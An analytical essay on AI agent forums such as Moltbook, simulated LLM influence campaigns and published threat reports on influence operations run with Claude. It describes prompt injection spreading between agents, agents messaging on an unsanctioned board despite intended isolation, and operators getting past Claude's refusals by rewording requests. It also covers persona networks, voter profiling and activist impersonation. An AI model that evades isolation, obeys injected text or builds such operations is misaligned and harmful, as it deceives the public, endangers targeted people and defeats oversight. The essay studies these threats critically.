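Crustafarianism was a religion based on crustaceans and moulting. Somebody claimed on X that an agent had founded it and gathered 43 prophets while its owner slept. PC Gamer's *Moltbook is like Reddit but only AI agents are allowed* quotes the cybersecurity lecturer Shaanan Cohney, who thought the model had "almost certainly" been directly instructed to create a religion. This is an expert's judgement and does not document the agent's prompts.

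Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to people's marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Because the database was exposed, nobody can be sure who wrote any post from the first few days, when most of the famous ones appeared. Promotion was also common from the start. *Welcome to Moltbook*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the top posts on the first Saturday, and several were advertisements for memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes.

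Li looked for the earliest post on each of six popular themes and checked whether its author posted on a regular schedule. Posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with accounts that posted irregularly. Anti-human manifestos began with an account Li could not classify, but they fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts after the forum reopened and owners had to reconnect their agents. Claims about a secret language fell less, from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent, and Li left their origin open. The sixth theme was the phrase from the skill file. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

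The fall in posts about Crustafarianism after the reopening does not show that people had been feeding the theme. Use of "my human" fell more, almost fourfold, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own file. Many new agents were also joining the forum, which would dilute any early fashion. The models may also have needed little prompting, because their training data includes a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines. There is good evidence that people staged some of the best-known posts, but nobody has established how many.

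### Telling agents from people by timing

Li's classification depends on the heartbeat. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it on a whim should break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

A perfectly regular account scores 0. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. The rest scored in between.

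Li's test can misclassify an agent that checks in regularly but posts irregularly. For example, an agent that wakes exactly every four hours might post at five check-ins in a row, find nothing worth posting at the next six, and then post again. The gaps between its posts would be 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, with an average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 9.6. Its score would be 1.09, so the test would classify it as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

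*Autoreflection* (2026) makes this objection and lists other causes of irregular posting, such as request limits, mentions that wake an agent early, or a laptop that shuts down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reports some of these problems in a study where the researchers ran their own agents. They had to restart sessions by hand when the server ran short of resources or Moltbook limited their requests. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest lasting accounts acted at irregular intervals, yet many of them typically left less than a minute between actions, a pace no person could keep up.

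Li tested the method mainly against the outage that followed the database exposure. In the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes to mean that human-run agents returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular accounts after the reopening to scheduled agents returning before people did. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, though the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. And because Moltbook had reset every key, each agent could return only after its owner reconnected it. A quick return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but is weak evidence of who wrote the posts.

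Regular timing is better evidence, because hardly anyone would post on the hour day and night for a week. But it only shows that software sent the posts. An owner can write a message and leave the agent to publish it at the next check-in, or write a personality file so detailed that it largely determines what the agent says. To learn who chose the words, a researcher would need the prompts and logs on the owner's computer, or agents whose instructions the researcher wrote.

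### One post, thousands of readers

A language model receives its owner's instructions, Moltbook's checklist and other agents' posts as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in text that an agent should treat as data, and the agent carries it out. This differs from planting false content for chatbots to repeat, which misleads a model without giving it instructions.

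Moltbook makes prompt injection worse in two ways. Thousands of agents fetch posts on a schedule, so one post can reach many of them without their owners doing anything. An agent that obeys an injected instruction can also post it again, spreading it to agents that never saw the original. The harm depends on what each owner has connected to their agent. An agent that can only use Moltbook might publish spam, while one with access to email could expose private messages.

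Attempts to direct other agents were common early on. Li cites the Simula Research Laboratory, which found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of the content it examined. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites another study in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained language that encouraged action, though much of that could be harmless advice. Neither figure measures how many agents obeyed. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the forum and found dozens of possible leaked passwords and keys. They could not confirm that any still worked, though some were several days old when they checked and others could not be tested.

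The checklist is another weak point. Agents download it again at every check-in, so anyone who gained control of Moltbook's server could change the instructions for all of them at once. Skills from other developers carry a similar risk. The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone* reported that the post with the most votes at the time warned that agents install skills without reading their source code. Cisco researchers tested one such skill for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. OpenClaw has a sandbox that isolates untrusted code, but version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still leaves it off by default.

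Knowing which account a message came from offers only weak protection, and the database exposure removed it. An outsider could have posted as an agent with a good reputation, and neither other agents nor their owners could have told the difference. Agents can also communicate where nobody has provided a forum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

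### The forum since Meta bought it

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. In June Moltbook claimed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, of which people had verified 206,839. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that only 183,565 accounts had posted or commented by the end of July, and only 45,507 of those had commented.

After a burst in the second week, the number of comments stayed fairly steady, but the number of posts kept falling. The archive behind *Attraction, Not Adaptation* held 3.1 million posts by 6 May, and Di Ciocco and colleagues had collected 3.3 million by 31 July. The two collections may not match exactly, but the great majority of posts seem to date from the first hundred days. Most accounts also soon stopped posting. Tens of thousands posted for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months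 or more.

The remaining discussion has become less focused. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the content of Moltbook's communities became less related to the communities' names over the six months, while on Reddit the match stayed about the same. Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 agents that posted regularly and found that each agent's output tended to grow more repetitive over the weeks.

Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 owners, all men, about how some agents kept producing varied and unusual posts. Owners of the more varied agents cared more about novelty, supplied a wider range of material and changed it when the posts became repetitive. Owners of more typical agents also noticed the repetition but minded it less. Stepping in more often did not by itself distinguish the two groups. The study cannot show that the owners' efforts caused the variety, and a measure of how unusual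 a post is cannot show whether the agent or its owner came up with it.

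## A simulated influence campaign run by ten agents

Outsiders cannot read the prompts behind most Moltbook accounts, so they can only guess which habits the agents developed on their own. Researchers who build their own social network write every prompt and can log every action. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) used such a network to study an influence operation. The researchers placed ten campaign agents among 40 organic agents, which stood in for ordinary users, and varied how much the campaign agents knew about one another.

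The researchers concluded that agents that only know who their teammates are coordinate almost as well as agents that hold regular strategy discussions. An operation without such discussions would be hard to investigate because it would leave no planning messages. But the experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, mainly because the agents that received a list of teammates were also told to coordinate with them.

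The October 2025 preprint reports three runs per condition, while the version published under the same title in April 2026 (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports ten.

### The simulated network

Every agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Orlando and colleagues gave the organic agents profiles drawn from real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election. Half of these agents shared the politics of the candidate the campaign promoted, and half opposed them. In the prompt for the campaign agents, the researchers told each one that it was a state-sponsored operator in an orchestrated influence campaign. Each campaign agent had to promote the candidate and spread a hashtag that only the campaign agents knew at the start.

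Each run had 50 steps. At every step, the program showed an agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from the rest. The agent could then post, comment, re-share, follow another account or stay silent, and a random draw helped determine which it did. There were no moderators or suspensions. Each step took about an hour of computing, so a run took about two days, which probably explains why there were so few runs.

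The three conditions differed only in what the campaign agents received:

- With a common goal, each agent knew the candidate and the hashtag but not who else was in the campaign.
- With known teammates, the prompt also named the other nine campaign agents.
- With collective deliberation, the agents had the same list of names and also held a private discussion every five steps. Each one read a summary of how the team's posts had performed and proposed three ideas. An orchestrator, which never posted, counted the proposals and sent the five most popular back to everyone.

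This orchestrator had less power than the kind that assigns tasks to other agents. It worked more like a clerk counting votes.

### Measuring coordination

Orlando and colleagues treated the team as a network, in which one agent has a link to another if it has commented on or re-shared that agent's posts. Density is the share of possible links that exist. A team of ten has 90 possible links, because each agent can link to nine others. Reciprocity is the share of existing links that go both ways.

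Co-share similarity measures how far two accounts re-share the same posts, whoever wrote them. Suppose two accounts re-share five posts each and have two in common. The basic calculation is:

similarity = posts in common ÷ √(first account's posts × second account's posts) = 2 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.4

The full measure gives more weight to posts that few accounts re-shared, because two accounts that both re-share an obscure post are more suspicious than two that both re-share the most popular post of the day. If the two posts that both accounts shared in the example had twice the weight of the others, the similarity would rise to 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. If they had half the weight of the others, it would fall to 2 ÷ 14, or 0.14.

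The table shows the results from the published version.

| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Density of the team's network | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity within the team | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of the team's own posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Co-share similarity within the team | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
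| Re-shares by organic agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by organic agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

The preprint's three runs gave nearly the same results, with 0.82, 0.96 and 0.94 for re-shares within the team and 0.74, 0.89 and 0.89 for density. The last three rows are identical in both versions, although the other results changed slightly, so those rows may still come from the original three runs.

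The published density and reciprocity cannot both follow the usual definitions. At a density of 0.90, 81 of the 90 possible links exist. The nine missing links can leave at most nine others without a return link, so reciprocity must be at least 72 ÷ 81, or 0.89, but the reported figure is 0.70. Perhaps Orlando and colleagues calculated density over pairs of agents, ignoring direction. If they used the same method throughout, the conditions can still be compared, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

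### More re-shares from the same audience

When the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, they focused more on one another, and organic agents re-shared their posts more. When the campaign agents deliberated, their average post got 59 per cent more re-shares from organic agents than when they had only a common goal.

Other signs of influence, including comments and audience diversity, barely changed. Audience diversity is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is highest when a campaign agent's interactions are spread evenly over its audience. Campaign accounts received 17 per cent of organic agents' follows in the first two conditions and 18 per cent in the third. This was slightly worse than chance, since they made up about 20 per cent of the accounts an organic agent could follow.

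The hashtag results are weaker evidence of the campaign's influence than they appear. The share of original posts that contained the hashtag rose from 42 to 47 and then 54 per cent, but these figures include the campaign's own posts. In the preprint, more than 80 per cent of the organic agents who favoured the candidate adopted the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts with it. Re-sharing one of those posts counted as adoption, though, and did not necessarily mean that the agent agreed with the message. In the published version, the conditions did not differ significantly in how quickly organic agents adopted the hashtag or how many exposures they needed.

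Chains of re-shares and comments also grew longer and wider, but Orlando and colleagues included the team's own re-shares in these chains. They did not measure whether any organic agent changed its opinion of the candidate.

### Whether the coordination emerged

The campaign agents' prompts specified the goal, the candidate and the hashtag, so only their tactics could have emerged.

Even with only a common goal, the agents directed 83 per cent of their re-shares to teammates they could not identify, compared with about 18 per cent if they had chosen accounts at random. The hashtag probably explains this. Every campaign agent had instructions to amplify it, and at first only campaign agents used it, so an agent that re-shared posts with the hashtag would mostly re-share its teammates without knowing it had any. This is coordination of a sort, but it follows fairly directly from the prompt.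 Because the share was already so high, it had little room to rise when the agents learned one another's names.

A more serious problem is that agents in the condition with known teammates received both a list of names and an order to help the agents on it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Orlando and colleagues write that they gave no explicit coordination guidelines and that "simply revealing" shared goals was enough. But the prompt they print includes the lines "You must actively coordinate your activities" and "Coordination is not optional". Agents were also instructed to think about what their teammates were doing and how to support it. A fourth condition, with the names but without the order, would have tested whether revealing shared goals was enough.

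The deliberating agents settled on five strategies, which Orlando and colleagues compare to those used in real influence operations. They included boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping to a consistent message, engaging receptive users and promoting one another. But the discussion prompt had asked the agents to focus on message consistency, audience engagement and collaborative strategies, so most of their list repeats the prompt.

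Imitation is the best candidate for emergent behaviour. Some agents that knew who their teammates were explained that they had repeated a message because it had already attracted engagement, or re-shared a post because several teammates had done so. Nothing in the prompt mentioned copying what had worked. However, the evidence is a few excerpts that the researchers selected, and a language model's explanation of its action may not describe what caused it.

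The experiment shows that ten agents with a goal, a list of colleagues and an order to cooperate can run a campaign for 50 steps without further human direction. Strategy meetings added a little, mainly by making the agents' posts and re-shares more alike. The result would matter to an operator whether or not the coordination was emergent.

### The statistics

With three runs per condition, chance is hard to rule out. Even if two conditions did not differ, all three runs in one would score higher than all three in the other 10 per cent of the time, counting both directions. No comparison between runs could therefore have reached the usual 5 per cent threshold with the test that Orlando and colleagues used.

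They acknowledged this for density and reciprocity and did not test them. For co-share similarity, they tested pairs of agents instead. A team of ten contains 45 pairs, so three runs provide 135 data points, but these are not independent because each agent belongs to nine pairs and all the agents in a run react to the same posts. If one post happens to spread early, many pairs will look alike for that reason alone, yet the test counts each pair as separate evidence.

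They compared the wording of every pair of posts in a similar way. In the published version, similarity rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 when agents knew their teammates. This difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), but with so many pairs, almost any difference can be statistically significant.

Ten runs are enough for a proper comparison. The increase in re-shares within the team, from 0.83 to 0.96, is large compared with the variation between runs. If the published spreads describe variation between runs, the rise in co-share similarity from 0.27 to 0.30 with known teammates is borderline, at about two standard errors, while the rise to 0.35 with deliberation is well beyond that. The published version nevertheless kept the tests over pairs.

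Orlando and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 100 campaign agents and 400 organic agents over 300 steps. Each agent had a 4 per cent chance of acting at each step, so it acted about 12 times. Network density was 0.028 with a common goal, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with deliberation, and co-share similarity was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40. Both measures were therefore higher when agents knew their teammates than with a common goal alone, although each condition seems to have been run only once. The network was densest with deliberation, whereas the small team's had been densest with known teammates and no deliberation. Reciprocity was no higher than 0.072, about a tenth of its value in the small team. The ten agents probably supported one another largely because they had so few accounts to interact with.

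### IO Factory: measuring simulated opinions

Orlando and colleagues did not run their simulation without a campaign, so they could not measure the campaign's overall effect. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran each simulation with and without a campaign, and gave every simulated user opinions that could change. Cha, Kunst and Schroeder worked on both *IO Factory* and the *Science* paper on malicious AI swarms.

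The main experiments had 10,000 civilians, the equivalent of organic agents, and 1,000 operators. A manager, which never posted, read reports on the campaign and sent the operators private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading content and adjusting the plan. Each active run had a matched baseline with the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager.

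A civilian's opinion on a topic is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as a judge rates how relevant and persuasive it is, which way it points and how confident the judge is. A fixed rule then changes the opinion:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

For example, suppose a post against public institutions has a persuasiveness of 0.6, a trust of 0.5, an update rate of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the two weights are set at 1. The post would lower a civilian's trust in public institutions by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.024, taking it from 6 to 5.976, for instance. Repeated encounters with the same post have less effect, down to a set minimum.

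Olejnik and colleagues measure a campaign's effect as "directional lift", the change in average opinion in the active run minus the change in the baseline. One campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three effects were statistically significant. Each campaign had 13 matched pairs of runs, and the tests compared runs rather than agents or posts, which is a sounder method than the one Orlando and colleagues used.

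The direction of the effects is much less informative than it looks. Under the rule, a post that the judge considers favourable to the campaign can move a civilian towards the campaign's target or leave them where they were, but it cannot cause a backlash or make them suspicious of the next post. Adding 1,000 operators who post such material will therefore almost certainly move average opinion their way. The size of the shift depends on settings the researchers chose, such as the update rate. Gemma 4 31B, the model used in the reported runs, also seems to have written the posts and judged how persuasive they were.

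Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by nearly the same amount, but by the end civilians' own posts were about three times as likely to be about Russia as about eating insects. In the campaign against public institutions, 90 per cent of the recorded encounters changed an opinion, compared with about a third or less for the other two topics. At least in the model, how much people talk about a topic can therefore be a poor guide to how much their opinions have changed.

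A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software works at that scale. Olejnik writes on his blog that the larger runs gave results consistent with the smaller ones, but the paper's conclusions about opinion are based only on the matched runs. IO Factory also has no condition in which operators work without a manager, so it lacks the comparison that interested Orlando and colleagues. It measures what a whole campaign does under the chosen rules, but does not show how much of that depends on coordination.

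### Which tactics do most harm

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) uses an older and much simpler model, without language models, to study what a campaign should try to do. It simulates a network of up to 10,000 accounts. Each account either posts something new or re-shares something from its short feed, favouring posts that look good. Human accounts' posts are as good as they look, but bots, which are fake accounts under common control, produce worthless posts that can look better than they are.

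Lou and colleagues compared three tactics for bots: infiltrating the network by getting more people to follow them, making their posts more deceptive, and seeking influential followers. Infiltration did the most damage. The average quality of posts fell sharply once humans followed about 1 per cent or more of the bots, and beyond that point it hardly mattered how deceptive the posts were.

Targeting influential people helped the bots surprisingly little. It did slightly more harm than picking followers at random below the 1 per cent threshold, and less harm above it. An influential person's feed has limited space, so once it is full of junk, it can't hold any more. Bots that concentrate on a few popular accounts also miss many ordinary users.

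Lou and colleagues compared their model with real data, which was not done for the other two simulations. In both the model and real Twitter data, human re-sharing of poor-quality material grows faster than bot activity. The model can also reproduce a finding that true and false news were about equally popular on Facebook. The group had earlier offered an explanation of that finding without bots, but retracted it after discovering an error. With different settings, the new model can instead make false news more popular than true news, so matching either pattern is not a demanding test.

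Menczer, writing in Salon in February 2026, reported that infiltration was also "by far the most effective" tactic in a simulation his group ran in 2025. He argues that AI agents make infiltration easier, because an agent can chat with a sports fan about the latest game until the fan follows it. He may be right, but the 2019 model does not test this, because it takes the level of infiltration as given and calculates the damage. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, coordination did not increase the campaign's share of organic agents' follows. If followers matter as much as Lou and colleagues suggest, coordination improved the less important part of the ten agents' work.

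### Simulated users and real ones

The organic agents are the weakest part of these experiments, since nobody knows how closely they resemble people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations built on language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). In fourteen of the studies, experts, crowd-workers or language models judged how realistic the simulation was. At worst, researchers asked a model whether its own behaviour was believable. Researchers simulating social media tended to check whether the posts looked like real posts, although they usually wanted to test how a platform's features or algorithms affect social dynamics.

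*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls this a "validation crisis" and recommends comparing simulated users with what real users did. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews which found that simulated people drift towards an "average persona" and mostly vary less than real populations. This could seriously distort a simulated campaign, because if the organic agents who favour a candidate are all very similar, a message that works on one will work on nearly all of them.

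Ye and Ferrara, who worked on the simulated campaign, also co-wrote *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which asks researchers to stop overselling such work. The team had agents play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate in each of ten rounds, and gave them the same persona either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change produced a gap of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

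Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten made agents interact more with others who shared their views, while changing the length of their memory had no significant effect. A researcher could not easily have predicted which choice would matter. They ran every condition 30 times and treated each run as a single data point. The simulated campaign falls short of that standard because its main results come from one model and one wording of each prompt.

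Ye and colleagues respond to three likely objections. The first is that every research method is sensitive to its set-up. They answer that other fields have developed routine checks for this and simulations need their own. The second is that simulations should only be used to suggest hypotheses. They partly agree, but note that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, and they want the strictest checks for those cases. The third is the cost of checking, which they suggest limiting by testing only the set-up choices most likely to affect the claim.

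These answers are reasonable but incomplete. A result can hold across every change of model and wording and still be wrong about people, because all the models may misrepresent them in the same way. Ye and colleagues accept that even a robust simulation is weaker evidence than a study of people.

Orlando and colleagues defend their results more narrowly, as comparisons between conditions rather than estimates of real-world impact, and they plan to calibrate future simulations with data from confirmed operations. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The comparative defence is fairly convincing for what happened inside the team, because a campaign agent is the same kind of software that a real operator could use, not a stand-in for a person. It is less convincing for re-shares by organic agents, because real users might respond differently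 to a team that constantly promotes itself. They might find it annoying, for instance.

The publicity made broader claims than the paper. Luca Luceri, one of the paper's authors, says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that the threat is "already technically possible". That is a fair claim about coordination between agents. The article also warns that such agents could make fringe views appear mainstream, but whether they could depends on how people respond, and no people took part in the experiment.

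## Influence and surveillance operations built on Claude and ChatGPT

In the simulated campaigns, researchers wrote the prompts and software stood in for the public. Real operators write their own prompts, and if they use a hosted model, those prompts pass through the developer's servers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, search this traffic for misuse, ban the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases as threat reports. These reports are the closest outsiders can get to a real operator's instructions, but they are one-sided, because each company chooses which of its cases to publish and outsiders can't read the prompts themselves.

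### An influence service with over 100 personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with a fixed political leaning. Claude wrote the personas' replies in the appropriate languages, wrote prompts for image generators, and judged the resulting images.

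Unusually, Claude also chose what the accounts did. When a persona came across somebody else's post, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it. If a real user in Nairobi complained about a new tax, for example, Claude might have one persona agree in a comment, a second share the post and a third ignore it, depending on each persona's politics and what the client wanted.

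Anthropic calls Claude an orchestrator in this case, but the accounts under it were not agents, because they only carried out its choices. In effect, a single model answered the same question for a hundred personas, each time with a different persona description in its prompt.

People still made the commercial decisions, including which clients to take and what to promote. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, mostly by expressing moderate views. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state campaigns but could not confirm that any state was involved.

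None of the operation's posts went viral. Its personas "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts, but that figure counts the real users they approached, not how many replied or changed their minds.

### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. Four of these were organised in quite different ways. A platform sold from Istanbul managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, mainly for use in Malaysian politics. One person in Bangladesh produced invented news in bulk. A French advertising agency ran about 70 invented news outlets. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, worked through a shared AI agent.

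| Task | Malaysian platform | Bangladeshi pipeline | Invented outlets | MEK-aligned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | The operator and any clients, with voter profiles from software that Claude helped build | One person | The agency, probably for paying clients | Staff, with profiles of people inside Iran |
| Writing | Claude rewrote news and drafted dossiers | Claude, in fixed batches | Claude | The shared agent, with people correcting it |
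| Publishing | Account software that Claude helped build | A script for YouTube, plus livestreams | An automated system and linked X accounts | Automated Instagram accounts, staffed media outlets, and the agent in private chats |
| Measuring results | A dashboard that Claude helped build | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Refusals | Several, after which the operator softened the wording | None reported | None reported | None reported |
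| Breakout Scale | Category Two | Category Three | Category Two | Category Two |

### Malaysia: the model as engineer

In the Malaysian case, the operator used Claude mainly for programming, including to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system used census and electoral data to look for divisions over race, religion and royalty. Other parts of the platform ran the fake accounts, tracked their likes and views, and rewrote real Malaysian journalism for an invented outlet called Malaysia Pulse. The outlet also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming the sources.

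A customer could set how many artificial views a politician's account should receive. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for a senior official, but these came from the operator's own software and Anthropic could not verify them. Even if accurate, they count activity that the platform manufactured, not how many Malaysians saw the material. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread to real communities.

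The operator also had Claude work on dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused to work on one dossier, which it identified as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued.

Much less is certain about who was behind the platform than about what it did. Anthropic linked it to an Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, but named no customer. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no dates for the operation and established no connection to the prime minister or his office. The request for a million views could have come from an admirer, a contractor or a salesman preparing a demonstration.

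The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* reports that the Turkish company Anthropic accused has denied involvement. In DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026), however, the denial comes from Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, a firm that also uses the initials BBS and says it only has a similar name. If both outlets are reporting the same statement, it is a claim of mistaken identity, and the accused company has not yet responded.

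The operator had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The regulator denied involvement in the activity. In a written answer to parliament on 17 November 2026, the communications ministry said the regulator was still seeking details from Anthropic, according to CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026).

### Bangladesh: one person and a script

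The Bangladeshi operation ran a pipeline in which a program repeatedly sent Claude the same request, for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which is what 100 runs would produce. The operator spread the work over 29 Claude accounts. Further steps turned the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled videos on YouTube well in advance.

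The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy, watching livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for any of this.

Once the program was running, the operator had few decisions left to make, because the code set the party line, the tone and the size of each batch, and Claude generated the specific false claims. Of the four operations, this one comes closest to the "minimal human oversight" in Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a malicious swarm. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the pipeline maintained personas or adjusted to viewers' responses, so it lacks much of the rest of the definition. It may have needed little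 supervision because it was simple.

The Bangladeshi operation has a higher rating, Category Three, than the Malaysian platform because videos matching its output appeared on several channels across several platforms. Anthropic could not identify every channel involved and found no evidence that the videos reached an audience beyond those channels. The scale records where content appeared, and a prolific operator with an upload script can post in many places. The higher rating therefore doesn't show that more people watched the Bangladeshi videos than saw the thousand Malaysian accounts.

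### Seventy outlets with one publisher

Anthropic traced the invented outlets to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, giving each a slant to suit the site's supposed readers. It sometimes turned one source story into two articles with opposite politics. The requests all specified the same output format, with set lengths and a fixed number of links, so software could publish the results without an editor. Each site had invented reporters and a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and shared the articles.

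The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. On 11 September 2025, several sites ran almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone differed by region, but independent newsrooms were very unlikely to have chosen the same story at the same moment. The sites also shared hosting, which connected them to a single operator. As with fox8, the coordination was easier to recognise than the machine-written text.

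Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the Congolese conflict, citing a heavy focus on the country in 318 articles. Those articles were under 4 per cent of the output, so the focus was not very heavy. The followers are better evidence, because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the Congo. Anthropic could not confirm who commissioned the work and found no evidence that a government directed it.

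Anthropic also says it disrupted the network early, before it could build an authentic audience. But most of the commenting accounts date from June and July 2025, and the earliest disruptions in the report are from December. The network therefore had at least four months and thousands of articles to attract readers, and it may simply have failed to do so.

### One agent shared by several people

The MEK-aligned network used an agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. Each workspace had its own long-term memory files, where users stored banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. With these files, the agent could keep producing content without a person directing every session. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine into memory as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

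Anthropic found that the users did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate with one another, yet every workspace followed the same playbook. Much of the coordination seems to have come from the files. Moltbook's checklist had a similar effect on thousands of agents whose owners had never met. In the simulated campaign, by contrast, the researchers expected agents to coordinate because the agents knew who their teammates were. Viktor's users could produce a consistent message without knowing who the others were.

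People still worked in a hierarchy, in which correctors passed drafts to managers and a committee approved content. At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the MEK's political front. Anthropic thinks central direction is likely but could not verify how much there was.

The agent's most intrusive task was to impersonate a real activist. It read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to software. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

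The network also collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history, probably to tailor its messages to them. It analysed about 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. The conversations served monitoring as well as influence, because people who argue politics with an agent also reveal what they think and fear.

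The network is only Category Two on the Breakout Scale because its content stayed within its own media outlets and accounts. That rating is reasonable for spread, but it is a poor guide to harm because a file combining a person's opinions and arrest history could endanger them if the Iranian authorities obtained it, even if nobody shared the network's posts.

### Operations that reached an audience

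The operations with the widest reach mostly used AI to support an institution that already had an audience or looked credible enough to have one. Anthropic rated an operation in the Central African Republic Category Four. It was built around Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts.

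In that operation, Claude also helped to manage people. It drafted job descriptions, a scheme for scoring staff, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operator relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and kept using it.

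In another case, four people used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. They could publish through established channels, but the only Telegram post for which Anthropic gives a view count had about 2,000 views. Anthropic doesn't know how much of the outlets' output came from these accounts.

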